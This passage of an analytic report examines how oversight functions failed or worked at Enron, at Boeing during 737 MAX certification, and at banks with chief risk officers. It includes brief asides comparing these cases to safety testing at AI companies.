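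Fastow had negotiated for the other side. He had told the board that he would not gain from the Enron shares in the deal, but his family foundation put $25,000 into a partnership with an interest in the settlement and received $4.5 million within about two months. Two other Enron employees each put in $5,800 and received about $1 million. Investigators found no evidence that any of the three had permission, and all three had certified that they complied with the code.

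A reviewer who could not price options could still have seen what was wrong by asking what Swap Sub owned, where it got those assets, and who would be paid when the deal ended.

### What the controls did in practice

The board set no special controls for LJM1's later dealings with Enron. It adopted some for LJM2 in October 1999, and others followed in October 2000 and February 2001. By October 2000, LJM2 had done 21 deals with Enron, according to Fastow's presentation.

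| Promised control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Buy and Richard Causey, the chief accounting officer, review and approve every deal | Causey mainly checked that the business unit had signed, and Buy looked mainly at Enron's risk. Some deals never reached them. |
| Skilling approves every deal | His signature is missing from many approval sheets. He said he had not been required to approve the deals. |
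| Staff complete a special approval sheet for each deal | The compliance boxes came already ticked. Some deals closed before anyone had completed the sheet. |
| Nobody who reports to Fastow negotiates for Enron | In at least 13 deals with LJM2, Enron's negotiators reported to him. |
| The audit committee reviews the deals every year | It spent at most half an hour each year on a list one or two pages long. The first list left out two of ten deals. |
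| The finance committee reviews the deals every quarter | It did so once. |
| The compensation committee reviews Fastow's earnings from the partnerships | It never got the figure. |

The last of these might have revealed the most. Charles LeMaistre, who chaired the compensation committee, twice asked Enron's pay officer for the outside income of all top executives. He didn't name Fastow because he wanted to avoid starting gossip, and he dropped the matter when he got no answer. A year later, after a newspaper had reported on the partnerships, he asked Fastow directly and learned that his outside income was $45 million. LeMaistre wrote "incredible" in the margin of his notes, and the board put Fastow on leave the next day.

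Jeffrey McMahon, the treasurer, reported to Fastow and had to deal with Fastow's partnerships on Enron's behalf. He told investigators that he took his concerns to Skilling in March 2000. In his notes for the meeting, he wrote that he was under pressure to do a deal he thought bad for shareholders, and that "bonuses do get affected". Skilling remembered discussing only McMahon's pay. McMahon soon accepted a transfer, and neither man told the board. McMahon's successor as treasurer, Ben Glisan, was one of the two employees who had made $1 million from the Rhythms settlement.

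Better execution would have solved only part of the problem. Most of the controls were designed on the assumption that an Enron business unit was selling something and wanted a high price for it. On some deals, Buy's staff did check that the price LJM2 paid was in line with what Enron had paid for the asset. Powers and colleagues write that this was apparently the only proper examination of substance in the whole review process, and that price was not the problem. In the worst deals, it was unclear whether Enron was really selling anything. Enron's controls therefore showed both policy-practice and means-ends decoupling.

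### How RAC lost its sceptics

RAC had people who understood the Rhythms deal, including Vince Kaminski, who led a research group that specialised in pricing options. He told the board's investigators that he had strongly advised Buy against the deal because Fastow had a conflict of interest, LJM1 would benefit much earlier than Enron, and Swap Sub held mostly Enron shares. Buy did not recall any such conversation. He said RAC had found Swap Sub's ability to pay too low and recommended changes that improved it. Buy later invoked his right against self-incrimination at the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Financial Collapse of Enron* (2002), so members could not question him there about the differences between the two accounts.

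If Buy is right, RAC did change the deal, but not enough. In early 2000 Enron's accountants asked Kaminski's group to test the structure, and the group calculated a 68% chance that Swap Sub would default. The accountants told Kaminski they had suspected that a default was likely.

By then Kaminski no longer worked in RAC. In trial testimony reproduced by Famous Trials, he said that Skilling called him in mid-July 1999, about two weeks after the Rhythms deal closed, and moved his group into the trading business. Skilling told him people had complained that Kaminski's staff acted "more like cops", preventing deals instead of helping with them. Kaminski looked for the source of the complaints, and the only deal he could remember his group opposing in June or July was Rhythms.

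This is one man's account of a telephone call, and the timing doesn't prove that Rhythms was the reason. But the group's work that month, July 1999, is suggestive, because its analysts helped Glisan design and price additional options to improve the Rhythms hedge. Enron still valued their mathematical skills, but used them to help carry out a deal that Kaminski said he had opposed.

RAC's record on ordinary investments was also poor, by its own account. Enron's *Investment Portfolio Lessons Learned* (2000) is a draft presentation that Buy was to go through with Skilling that November. Of 167 equity investments, 81 were doing worse than expected. Enron had put over $352 million into 23 oil and gas drilling partnerships, of which 12 had failed completely. It had also invested $123 million in steel plants despite having no expertise in steel. The draft blames intense pressure to close deals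 for the sake of earnings, and says Enron either did not understand the risks or ignored them once identified. RAC accepts part of the blame for not assessing the risks properly.

According to the draft, Enron recorded the expected profit on an investment immediately, so dealmakers had little reason to care how it turned out. That incentive would have made any reviewer's job harder. On 31 investments that later failed or ran into trouble, Enron had at one point booked as much as $304 million in expected profits. The draft does not separate the risks that staff missed from those that management ignored.

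### The auditor

Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, or $1 million a week. Consulting accounted for $27 million of this, more than the audit itself. Andersen also did internal audit work and helped to design some of the deals whose accounting it then approved. Most directors saw this as an advantage, since the auditors were involved from the start. (Outside evaluators of AI models, whom the developer often pays or admits, can face a similar conflict.)

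Andersen did pass on some of its worries. According to a colleague's lawyer, Duncan told the audit committee in February 1999 that some of Enron's accounting was "pushing the limits". Jaedicke did not recall this and said that Andersen usually expressed comfort. On 5 February 2001, 14 Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflict of interest and his earnings from LJM, and decided to keep Enron. A week later Duncan told the audit committee that the audit had found no material weaknesses. Powers and colleagues found no evidence that he mentioned the partners' concerns.

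In March 2001 Andersen removed Carl Bass, a senior partner who had disagreed with some of Enron's accounting, from his role overseeing the Enron work. Enron had requested the change, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The directors said they had not known about this. None of the audit committee members had ever telephoned Andersen. Only Jaedicke had any contact with its staff outside official meetings, and he rarely did.

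### The review of Sherron Watkins's warning

In 2000 Enron set up four more vehicles, the Raptors, on the same principle as Swap Sub, and used them to hide almost $1 billion of investment losses. Sherron Watkins, an Enron accountant who had worked at Andersen, wrote to Lay about the Raptors in August 2001, just after Skilling suddenly resigned. She feared that Enron would "implode in a wave of accounting scandals".

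Lay found the letter thoughtful and alarming. He and the general counsel, James Derrick, asked Vinson & Elkins to look into it, although Watkins objected to the firm because it had worked on the Raptors. Derrick and the firm agreed that its lawyers would not question Andersen's accounting advice or examine individual partnership deals in detail. The lawyers interviewed eight Enron officers and two Andersen partners, and then Watkins.

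On 15 October they reported that a wider independent investigation was not warranted, but warned of "bad cosmetics" and possible lawsuits. The next day Enron announced a $544 million charge and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity, both connected with LJM2.

Powers and colleagues conclude that the scope of Vinson & Elkins's review largely determined its result. Their own team found the worst problems by examining the deals in detail and using independent accountants, both of which Vinson & Elkins had agreed not to do. Watkins got some facts wrong but was right on several important points. Her warning reached the chief executive within days, so the reporting channel worked, but the company then chose an investigation that was unlikely to confirm her claims.

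### The directors' defence

All 13 directors who spoke to the Senate subcommittee denied that the board had failed in its duties. John Duncan, a director who shared a surname with the Andersen partner, testified that management and the auditors had known of the problems and kept quiet. Winokur called a directorship a part-time job and said directors could not be blamed for failing to fix problems that others had hidden from them.

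Much of this is true. In May 2000 Fastow told the finance committee to expect a return of about 18% for LJM2, but that October he showed the partnership's investors a projection of 51%. In February 2001 nobody told the board's committees that two of the Raptors owed Enron about $175 million more than they could pay. The directors did not know that other employees had a stake in the Rhythms settlement.

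The Senate subcommittee replied that the board already knew enough to demand more information. It had approved Fastow's conflict of interest three times. In handwritten notes on the first Raptor proposal, the company secretary wrote that it "does not transfer economic risk", although transferring risk is the purpose of a hedge. Directors had also heard that LJM2 produced $2 billion in cash flow for Enron in about six months while Fastow spent three hours a week on it, and none asked how.

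Many of the directors also had reasons not to press management. Enron valued their pay at about $350,000 each in 2000, more than twice the average at large American companies. One member of the audit committee received another $72,000 as a consultant that year. Enron and Lay had donated to a cancer centre that LeMaistre and another director had led.

### How far a fraud case carries over

Fastow pleaded guilty to fraud charges in 2004, and a jury convicted Skilling in 2006. Even reviewers who have real authority and use it can fail if colleagues lie to them, so Fastow's misleading figures and the employees' false certificates are weak evidence about a company whose staff are honest. A missing signature on an AI company's release form would also not suggest that someone was stealing.

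But much of what went wrong did not require anyone to lie. Fastow's conflict of interest was stated in the papers the directors approved. Buy and Causey could take a narrow view of their jobs without deceiving anyone, and Vinson & Elkins could openly accept a narrow assignment. The same failures can happen at companies where no one commits a crime. Valukas found no legal fault in Lehman's risk management, though executives there had also overruled their risk staff.

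The case of Whitewing, another entity that bought assets from Enron, helps to distinguish bad oversight from deception. In September 1999 the board agreed to take Whitewing off Enron's books while backing $1.4 billion of its related debt with Enron shares. Whitewing later bought at least $2 billion of Enron's assets. Papers for the finance committee openly described it as an off-balance-sheet vehicle for buying those assets, and no director claimed that anyone had misled the board about it. In October 2000 the committee saw a chart showing that such entities held $27 billion of Enron's $60 billion in assets, and nobody objected.

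## Boeing's delegated safety oversight and the 737 MAX

Risk staff at Lehman and Enron had only the authority their managers gave them, but about 1,500 Boeing employees could decide on behalf of the US government whether parts of the company's aircraft met the safety rules. They did not stop a flight control system that could push the 737 MAX into a dive. Two nearly new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019.

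The main source on how this happened is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. The committee's Democratic majority staff prepared it and judged both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) harshly. Their account of who knew what is stronger than their inferences about motive, because it rests largely on Boeing's own emails and engineering documents. They examined no other manufacturer, so the report is not evidence of how well the same system works elsewhere.

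### How Boeing's employees came to act for the regulator

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer has to show that the design complies with the safety regulations, and the FAA has to find that it does. The FAA doesn't have enough staff to examine every part of an airliner, and the manufacturer's engineers usually know the product better. US law therefore lets the agency delegate much of the work, as regulators in other countries do. In 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

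The current arrangement, the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), dates from 2005. The FAA authorizes a company, and the company chooses employees to make findings on the FAA's behalf. During the MAX project these employees were called authorized representatives. The FAA meant to delegate findings on well-understood, low-risk designs and stay directly involved in anything new or critical to safety.

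Authorized representatives were supposed to put the FAA's interests first, but Boeing paid and supervised them. (AI companies that test their own models rely on staff in much the same position.) Under the older system, the FAA appointed engineers individually, and a contact at the agency oversaw each one's work. Under the ODA, Boeing appointed and managed the representatives, and its managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's specialists. The FAA wanted this partly so that its specialists would have fewer inquiries to answer. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, later found that the extra layers had prevented representatives from freely raising concerns with the agency.

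An engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that designees used to know they would lose their livelihood if they stopped making the decisions the FAA would make. "That check is no longer there," the engineer said. The FAA could still remove a representative, but it rarely did.

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 42 to 45 staff, including about 24 engineers, only six of whom were senior. Each engineer oversaw roughly 60 representatives on average and also had certification work to do. The ratio had hardly changed by February 2021, according to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), also written by Democratic staff.

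The FAA also delegated more of the MAX's certification to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification plans. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

### Why the MAX needed new software

In 2011 Boeing decided to update the 737, a 1960s design, to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The new engines were too big for the old position under the wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled when its nose pointed steeply upward. Engine thrust could raise the nose further, and in one required test manoeuvre the control column went slack, although the rules called for a smooth response.

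Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It acted when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one per flight.

Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without training in a simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on order and an option on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing almost $400 million with that one customer. Any new system that pilots had to learn about put this goal at risk.

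### The hazard rating and the slow pilot

Aircraft engineers rate each possible failure by how bad its effects would be, and the rating determines how reliable the system has to be. FAA guidance sets out roughly these levels:

| Rating | Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Smaller safety margins or noticeably more work for the crew | Once in 100,000 flight hours |
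| Hazardous | The crew may not be able to cope reliably, and a few people may die | Once in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Probable loss of the aircraft | Once in a billion flight hours, and never from a single failure |

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. That rating allowed the system to depend on one sensor.

The rating assumed that pilots would react quickly. Under FAA guidance, they should be able to respond within four seconds, and Boeing recorded about four seconds as typical in its own tests. But in November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic", because by then nobody could stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed. So the same failure was major or catastrophic depending on a few seconds of reaction time. If Boeing had based the rating on the slow case, the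 rules would have required a redesign so that one bad sensor could not activate MCAS.

One test pilot's slow response does not show how often airline pilots would be slow, but airline crews who had never heard of MCAS were unlikely to do better. Boeing evidently thought the result mattered, since it included it in at least six versions of an internal requirements document between 2015 and 2018. At least four authorized representatives knew about the result, but the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing said it had not been required to share the documents.

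### What the representatives knew as MCAS changed

In the spring of 2013, a group of Boeing employees discussed what to call MCAS. They warned in their minutes that presenting it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS inside Boeing but describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. An authorized representative agreed to the plan, and the committee found no sign that he told the FAA the reason for it.

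Boeing replied in 2020 that its staff had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS, naming it and describing it as new. The committee accepts that the FAA received such information, but the details were spread among offices that did not combine them. The FAA wrote 88 issue papers on features of the MAX that needed special attention, and none was specifically about MCAS.

In December 2015 another representative emailed colleagues to ask whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but did not take the question to the FAA. MCAS was vulnerable, and Boeing did not change the design. The sensors stick out from the aircraft's nose, where birds and airport equipment can hit them, and they had a long record of damage. Boeing had already built a safer MCAS for an Air Force refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and let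 pilots override it by pulling back on the control column.

On 30 March 2016 Boeing's senior managers on the MAX approved a more powerful MCAS because test pilots had found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed. The new version could act at lower speeds and move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer and one of those who approved the change, told the committee he had not known that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond.

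About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. An official in the FAA's pilot training group, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it. The committee names no authorized representative who objected to the removal. In January 2019, three months after the Lion Air crash, the deputy head of Boeing's ODA unit still defended the omission in a letter to the FAA. Boeing had promised in a 2015 settlement that the two most senior people in its ODA would not advocate for the company.

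The FAA's test pilots knew about the redesign because it affected flights they took part in, but they did not pass the information on. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing's representatives learned of it only after the Lion Air crash. Boeing had not updated the certification plans, where the office should have been able to read about the change.

During a test flight in June 2016, MCAS repeatedly counteracted a pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft, or set the stabilizer so that it would fly level. A representative asked about the repeated activations and what would happen if the sensor data were wrong. A colleague answered that MCAS would shut down immediately, which was false. When an engineer asked whether the repeated activations were a safety issue, another replied, "I don't think this is safety", while noting that a pilot fighting the system could end up badly out of trim. Boeing made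 small adjustments and recorded "No real requirement violation". Nobody told the FAA about the representative's concerns.

The FAA had kept the approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated its final approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it marked the other "rejected" because the analysis needed corrections, and at the same time authorized Boeing to approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft in March.

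On both flights that crashed, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was far too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one. An alert was also supposed to warn MAX pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but on more than 80% of the fleet it did not work. Boeing discovered this in August 2017. A representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020 and did not tell the FAA. By the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault.

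### How much pressure the representatives felt

In November 2016, late in the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives about undue pressure. Of those who responded, 39% perceived such pressure, and 29% were concerned about what would happen to them if they reported it. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee.

These figures cover only the people who answered. They may overstate the problem if people with complaints were more likely to reply, or understate it if people who feared consequences stayed quiet in a survey run by their employer. The second figure is more worrying for a regulator that depends on representatives to come forward. Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, knew about the survey and told the committee that undue pressure was not a significant issue.

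The survey doesn't show that pressure caused the failure over MCAS. The representatives who raised concerns in 2015 and 2016 did so openly with colleagues, and the records describe them as accepting wrong or incomplete answers rather than being afraid to ask. Pressure may have affected what they did next, but they also had no duty to take their concerns to the FAA and no easy way to do so.

### When FAA managers overruled their own specialists

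Some of the serious objections came from inside the FAA, and there the specialists lost to their own management. The committee describes three cases:

- **The 787's batteries.** According to a former FAA engineer, a colleague proposed a steel box around the lithium batteries of Boeing's 787 in case they caught fire. Managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's ODA, which approved the batteries without a box. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded the 787 and then required a steel box.
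- **The MAX's rudder cable.** Fragments from an exploding engine could cut the cable that controls the rudder. At least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, concluded that the proposed way of showing that the design complied was not good enough. In 2017 a manager closed the matter, replying that the agency had followed its rules and procedures.
- **The 787's lightning protection.** Boeing stopped putting copper foil on part of the wing and built about 40 sets of wings without it before it had FAA approval. On 22 February 2019 the FAA's Boeing office rejected the change because it raised the risk of igniting fuel. Boeing appealed, and FAA management reversed the decision a week later.

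The battery case is the strongest evidence, because events proved the specialist right. The other two cases show that managers overruled experts but not that the experts were correct, and managers are entitled to weigh a small risk differently. The timing in the lightning case is still troubling. One FAA official told the committee's staff that Boeing had built the wings early to make a refusal too expensive. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, answered that manufacturers may build what they like at their own financial risk but need approval to deliver it.

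These overrides happened at the FAA, the government agency meant to check Boeing's own safety function. In the FAA's survey of its aviation safety staff in 2019 and 2020, 56% of respondents who worked on aircraft certification thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff replied, though, and 71% of all respondents said their immediate manager supported safety.

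### The defence of delegation

The FAA has delegated certification work for more than half a century, and flying became much safer over that time. In the 20 years before 2018, deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights fell by 95%. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, on roughly 10 million flights a year. Those figures would be hard to explain if the system routinely let dangerous designs through.

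But accident rates also depend on pilots, maintenance, air traffic control and aircraft that the FAA certified long ago. The ODA took full effect only in 2009. The FAA certified the 787 and the 737 MAX under it, and had to ground both. Two aircraft types are too few to condemn the arrangement, but most of the long safety record comes from the older system, in which the FAA chose the engineers and spoke to them directly.

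A better argument for delegation is that the FAA might have made the same mistake if it had done all the work. The assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds came from FAA guidance, and the agency's test pilots knew of the redesign. In January 2020 an expert committee appointed by the US transport secretary supported delegation and concluded that the FAA had followed its certification process on the MAX. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, had found in 2019 that the problem was Boeing's assumptions about pilots. Boeing had tested how pilots reacted to an unwanted MCAS activation alone, without the other warnings that a failed sensor would set off at the same time.

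The Joint Authorities Technical Review was more critical. It thought that FAA specialists who fully understood MCAS would probably have asked for a separate paper on it, which would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' main control over the nose. It also found that Boeing had not updated some certification documents after the redesign, so the claim that everyone followed the process is only partly true.

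### Compliance without safety

MCAS is largely a case of means-ends decoupling. Authorized representatives had the job of deciding whether a design met the requirements. When one representative worried in 2016 that pilots might be unable to counteract the software, Boeing treated this as a compliance question, found no violation and did not pursue it further. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA's draft review of how it had certified MCAS identified gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no "noncompliances".

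More representatives, or braver ones, would therefore have helped only if somebody had also re-examined the assumption about pilots' reaction times. That assumption determined the hazard rating, which determined how closely anyone looked at the system afterwards. Lehman's stress tests had a similar weakness, because staff ran them faithfully on a list of assets that no longer matched what the bank owned.

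Some of Boeing's conduct plainly broke the rules. The FAA told the committee that Boeing had to deliver every MAX with a working sensor alert because the alert was part of the approved design. In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set the MAX's training requirements.

### Boeing from 2019 to 2026

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. It let the aircraft fly again in November 2020 with an MCAS that compares both sensors. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that addressed several weaknesses in the ODA. According to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, the law requires the FAA to approve individual representatives and assign them safety advisers at the agency. It also bars the FAA from delegating work on safety-critical features until the agency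 has checked the assumptions about how people will behave. A year later the FAA had missed deadlines under the law and was still investigating undue pressure at Boeing.

Boeing made its January 2021 admission as part of a deal in which prosecutors agreed to drop a fraud charge after three years if the company kept to the deal's terms. On 5 January 2024, two days before that period ended, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, without killing anyone. A door plug is a panel that fills the space for an unused emergency exit.

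The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair, made no record of it and closed it without the four bolts that held it in place. In its final findings in 2025, the board blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and supervise its factory workers. It also faulted the FAA for not making Boeing fix repeated problems with its procedure for removing parts. The accident was a case of policy-practice decoupling because workers did not follow Boeing's rule requiring a record of the work.

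Seven weeks after the accident, an expert panel required by the 2020 law reported on Boeing's safety culture. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees over safety, and doubts among staff about whether they could report problems without retaliation. Boeing had by then reorganised how it supervised its representatives, and the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference. But managers could still punish a representative through pay or the rankings used to decide layoffs.

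In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing for violations around the time of the door plug accident. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, although the representative had decided the aircraft did not meet the standards.

Prosecutors decided in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the 2021 deal. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms that December. The Justice Department then stopped seeking a conviction and reached an agreement under which Boeing would pay or invest more than $1.1 billion. The judge criticised the agreement but dismissed the charge in November 2025. Forkner was the only individual prosecutors charged over the MAX, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

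After the crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the airworthiness certificate that each finished aircraft needs before delivery, first for the MAX in 2019 and then for the 787 in 2022. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that the FAA and Boeing issued the certificates in alternating weeks from September 2025, and that the FAA returned the job fully to Boeing in July 2026 because the two were reaching similar findings. The FAA had also limited MAX production to 38 a month after the door plug accident, and by the summer of 2026 it had raised the limit to 47.

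The FAA kept the ODA program and in 2025 renewed Boeing's authorization for three years, but it took longer to review new designs. Holloway (2026), in *FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, clearing way for deliveries*, reports that the largest version of the MAX won approval in October 2026 after years of delay. One cause was an engine anti-ice system that could overheat. Boeing had asked for an exemption to deliver a smaller version, the MAX 7, before fixing the problem, but withdrew the request in January 2024 under pressure from senators.

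The weekly turns let the FAA compare the company's checks directly with its own. The two agreed, which is fairly good evidence that Boeing's inspectors were not simply approving aircraft without properly checking them, although they knew that the FAA was watching. But an airworthiness check establishes whether a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is in a condition to fly safely. It doesn't re-examine the assumptions behind the design, and on both flights that crashed, MCAS worked as Boeing had designed it to.

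## Risk and safety functions that did constrain their organisations

Lehman, Enron and Boeing became case studies because they failed, which limits what anyone can learn from them. Suppose that nine out of ten failed banks had a chief risk officer (CRO) with no say over new deals. If nine out of ten surviving banks had the same arrangement, it would not explain which banks failed. Statisticians call the mistake of drawing conclusions from failures alone "selecting on the outcome".

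To avoid it, researchers have to compare firms that did badly with firms that didn't. Banks suit this comparison because there are many of them, they publish accounts, and the 2008 crisis hit them all at once. There are far too few aircraft makers or frontier AI companies for a similar comparison.

### Strong risk functions and smaller losses

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, set out to test whether a bank's risk function makes any difference or is merely ceremonial. Using company filings, they scored 72 listed US bank holding companies for each year from 1994 to 2009. These companies held 78% of US banking assets at the end of 2007. The score had six parts:

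- whether the bank had a CRO or someone in an equivalent job
- whether the CRO was an executive officer
- whether the CRO was among the five highest-paid executives
- the CRO's pay as a share of the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board committee overseeing risk had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average bank's

A statistical procedure set the weights, so the researchers did not have to decide which parts mattered most.

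The pay ratio is a proxy for the CRO's importance among the executives. It divides the CRO's pay, excluding shares and options, by the chief executive's total pay. If a CRO earns $600,000 and the chief executive $2 million, the ratio is 30%, close to the sample average of 31%. Companies have to publish the pay of only their five highest earners. For a CRO outside that group, Ellul and Yerramilli used the fifth-highest earner's ratio and subtracted one percentage point. If that person earned $500,000 and the chief executive again earned $2 million, the CRO's ratio would be 24%, though the true figure could be much lower. The method overstates the strength of weak risk functions, so it should make any benefit of strong ones harder to detect.

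The study's main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. The average bank's shares fell 4.7% on those days.

Banks with strong risk functions in 2005 and 2006 did better in the crisis, with fewer bad loans, higher profits and lower tail risk, meaning that their shares fell less on their worst days. A risk-function score one standard deviation higher, roughly the distance from an average bank to one in the top sixth, was associated with 11% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, the same difference in score was associated with tail risk about 5% lower in comparisons between banks, and 13% lower in comparisons of the same bank across years. A 13% reduction would still leave an average bank's shares falling by 4.1% on its worst days, instead of 4.7%.

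Shareholders of banks with high scores earned better returns in the crisis years but not in normal years. A board that strengthened its risk function in 2003 could therefore have shown investors little benefit from it until 2007.

One objection is that cautious banks appoint powerful risk officers and would have taken less risk anyway. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this. Banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions in the following years, and they strengthened them no faster than other banks did. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change, even after a crisis.

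Strong risk functions were still linked to lower tail risk when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference in culture. But culture can change. A new chief executive who wants a safer bank might promote the CRO and sell the riskiest assets in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that such changes could not explain the whole result, though they acknowledged that the effect of a strong risk function is very hard to separate from the effect of a change in culture.

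### Risk officers who encouraged risk

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, reached an almost opposite conclusion about the CRO's job itself. They studied banks' holdings of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. The study covered the 157 largest US banks from 1995 to 2010, according to a University of Toronto summary. Banks with a CRO used substantially more of the riskiest kinds, such as credit derivatives and privately negotiated swaps, but no more futures and forwards, which are older and safer. A bank that was simply growing would presumably have bought more of both.

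One explanation is the officers' goal. Risk managers gained influence in the financial turmoil of the 1980s and lost it in the boom of the 1990s. To show that they were still useful, they began to promise the highest profit for a given amount of risk instead of the least risk. By that standard, a bank operating well inside its limits is wasting capacity. In press material from the American Sociological Association, Pernell says that CROs saw derivatives as a way to bring risk up to the edge of what was allowed. After new rules in the early 2000s, banks promoted risk managers to show regulators that they took risk seriously.

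Pernell and her colleagues call the other explanation organisational licensing. Psychologists call it "moral licensing" when people who have done something good feel freer to misbehave afterwards, like someone who orders dessert because they went to the gym. In a bank, the managers of trading desks may police themselves less once somebody else is officially in charge of risk. If so, a ceremonial function is worse than none, because it weakens the existing informal caution. Engineers at an AI company could also become less careful if they expect a safety team to catch any problem before release.

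Licensing is an interpretation, since data on holdings cannot show why traders bought what they did. Causation could also run the other way, if banks that planned to expand in derivatives hired CROs to help them do it. Banks that held more derivatives did not necessarily lose more money. *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), UC Irvine's summary of a talk by Dobbin, adds that chief executives and institutional investors with large stakes could restrain the officers. Many Canadian banks also appointed CROs before the crisis but had far less trouble with derivatives. Pernell calls this a puzzle and wonders whether Canadian officers had different aims or stricter bosses.

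### What happened when the law required a risk officer

Both studies compared banks that had mostly chosen their own arrangements. The Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of July 2010, took that choice away from some of them. Rules under the Act required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a CRO as well.

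*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, treated the law as a natural experiment. It covers 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. Fifty-two were above the $10 billion threshold both when the law passed and when regulators measured their size in 2014. Fourteen of those had to add a risk committee, and the other 38 already had one.

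The method compares the changes in the two groups. Suppose daily share-price volatility fell by 1.0 percentage point at the 14 banks and by 0.8 points at the 38. The estimated effect of the new committees would be a reduction of 0.2 points, because the other 0.8 presumably came from things that affected all the banks, such as the end of the crisis.

Volatility fell in both groups, and slightly more at the banks that already had committees, though the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also compared banks just below the $10 billion line with banks just above it, and again found no significant difference. But with only 14 banks in the treated group, they could easily have missed a benefit as modest as the one Ellul and Yerramilli had found.

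The evidence on CROs is much thinner. Of the 23 banks above $50 billion, 19 already had one, so the law forced only four to appoint one. Volatility at those four rose by 0.4 percentage points relative to the others, or 23% of the typical bank's 1.7. The increase was statistically significant but disappeared when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. Risk had risen more in those two years at the banks that already had CROs, so it had further to fall afterwards, and that alone would make the other four look worse. The published version of the study, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), reports no evidence that either requirement changed bank risk.

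Between 2005 and 2015, the average number of times the word "risk" appeared in a bank's annual filing rose from 170 to 322.

### How far the three studies agree

| Study | What it compared | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Banks with strong and weak risk functions | Lower tail risk where the function was strong |
| Pernell and colleagues | Banks with and without a CRO | More of the riskiest derivatives at banks with a CRO |
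| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | Banks forced to add a committee or a CRO, and banks that already had one | No reliable effect |

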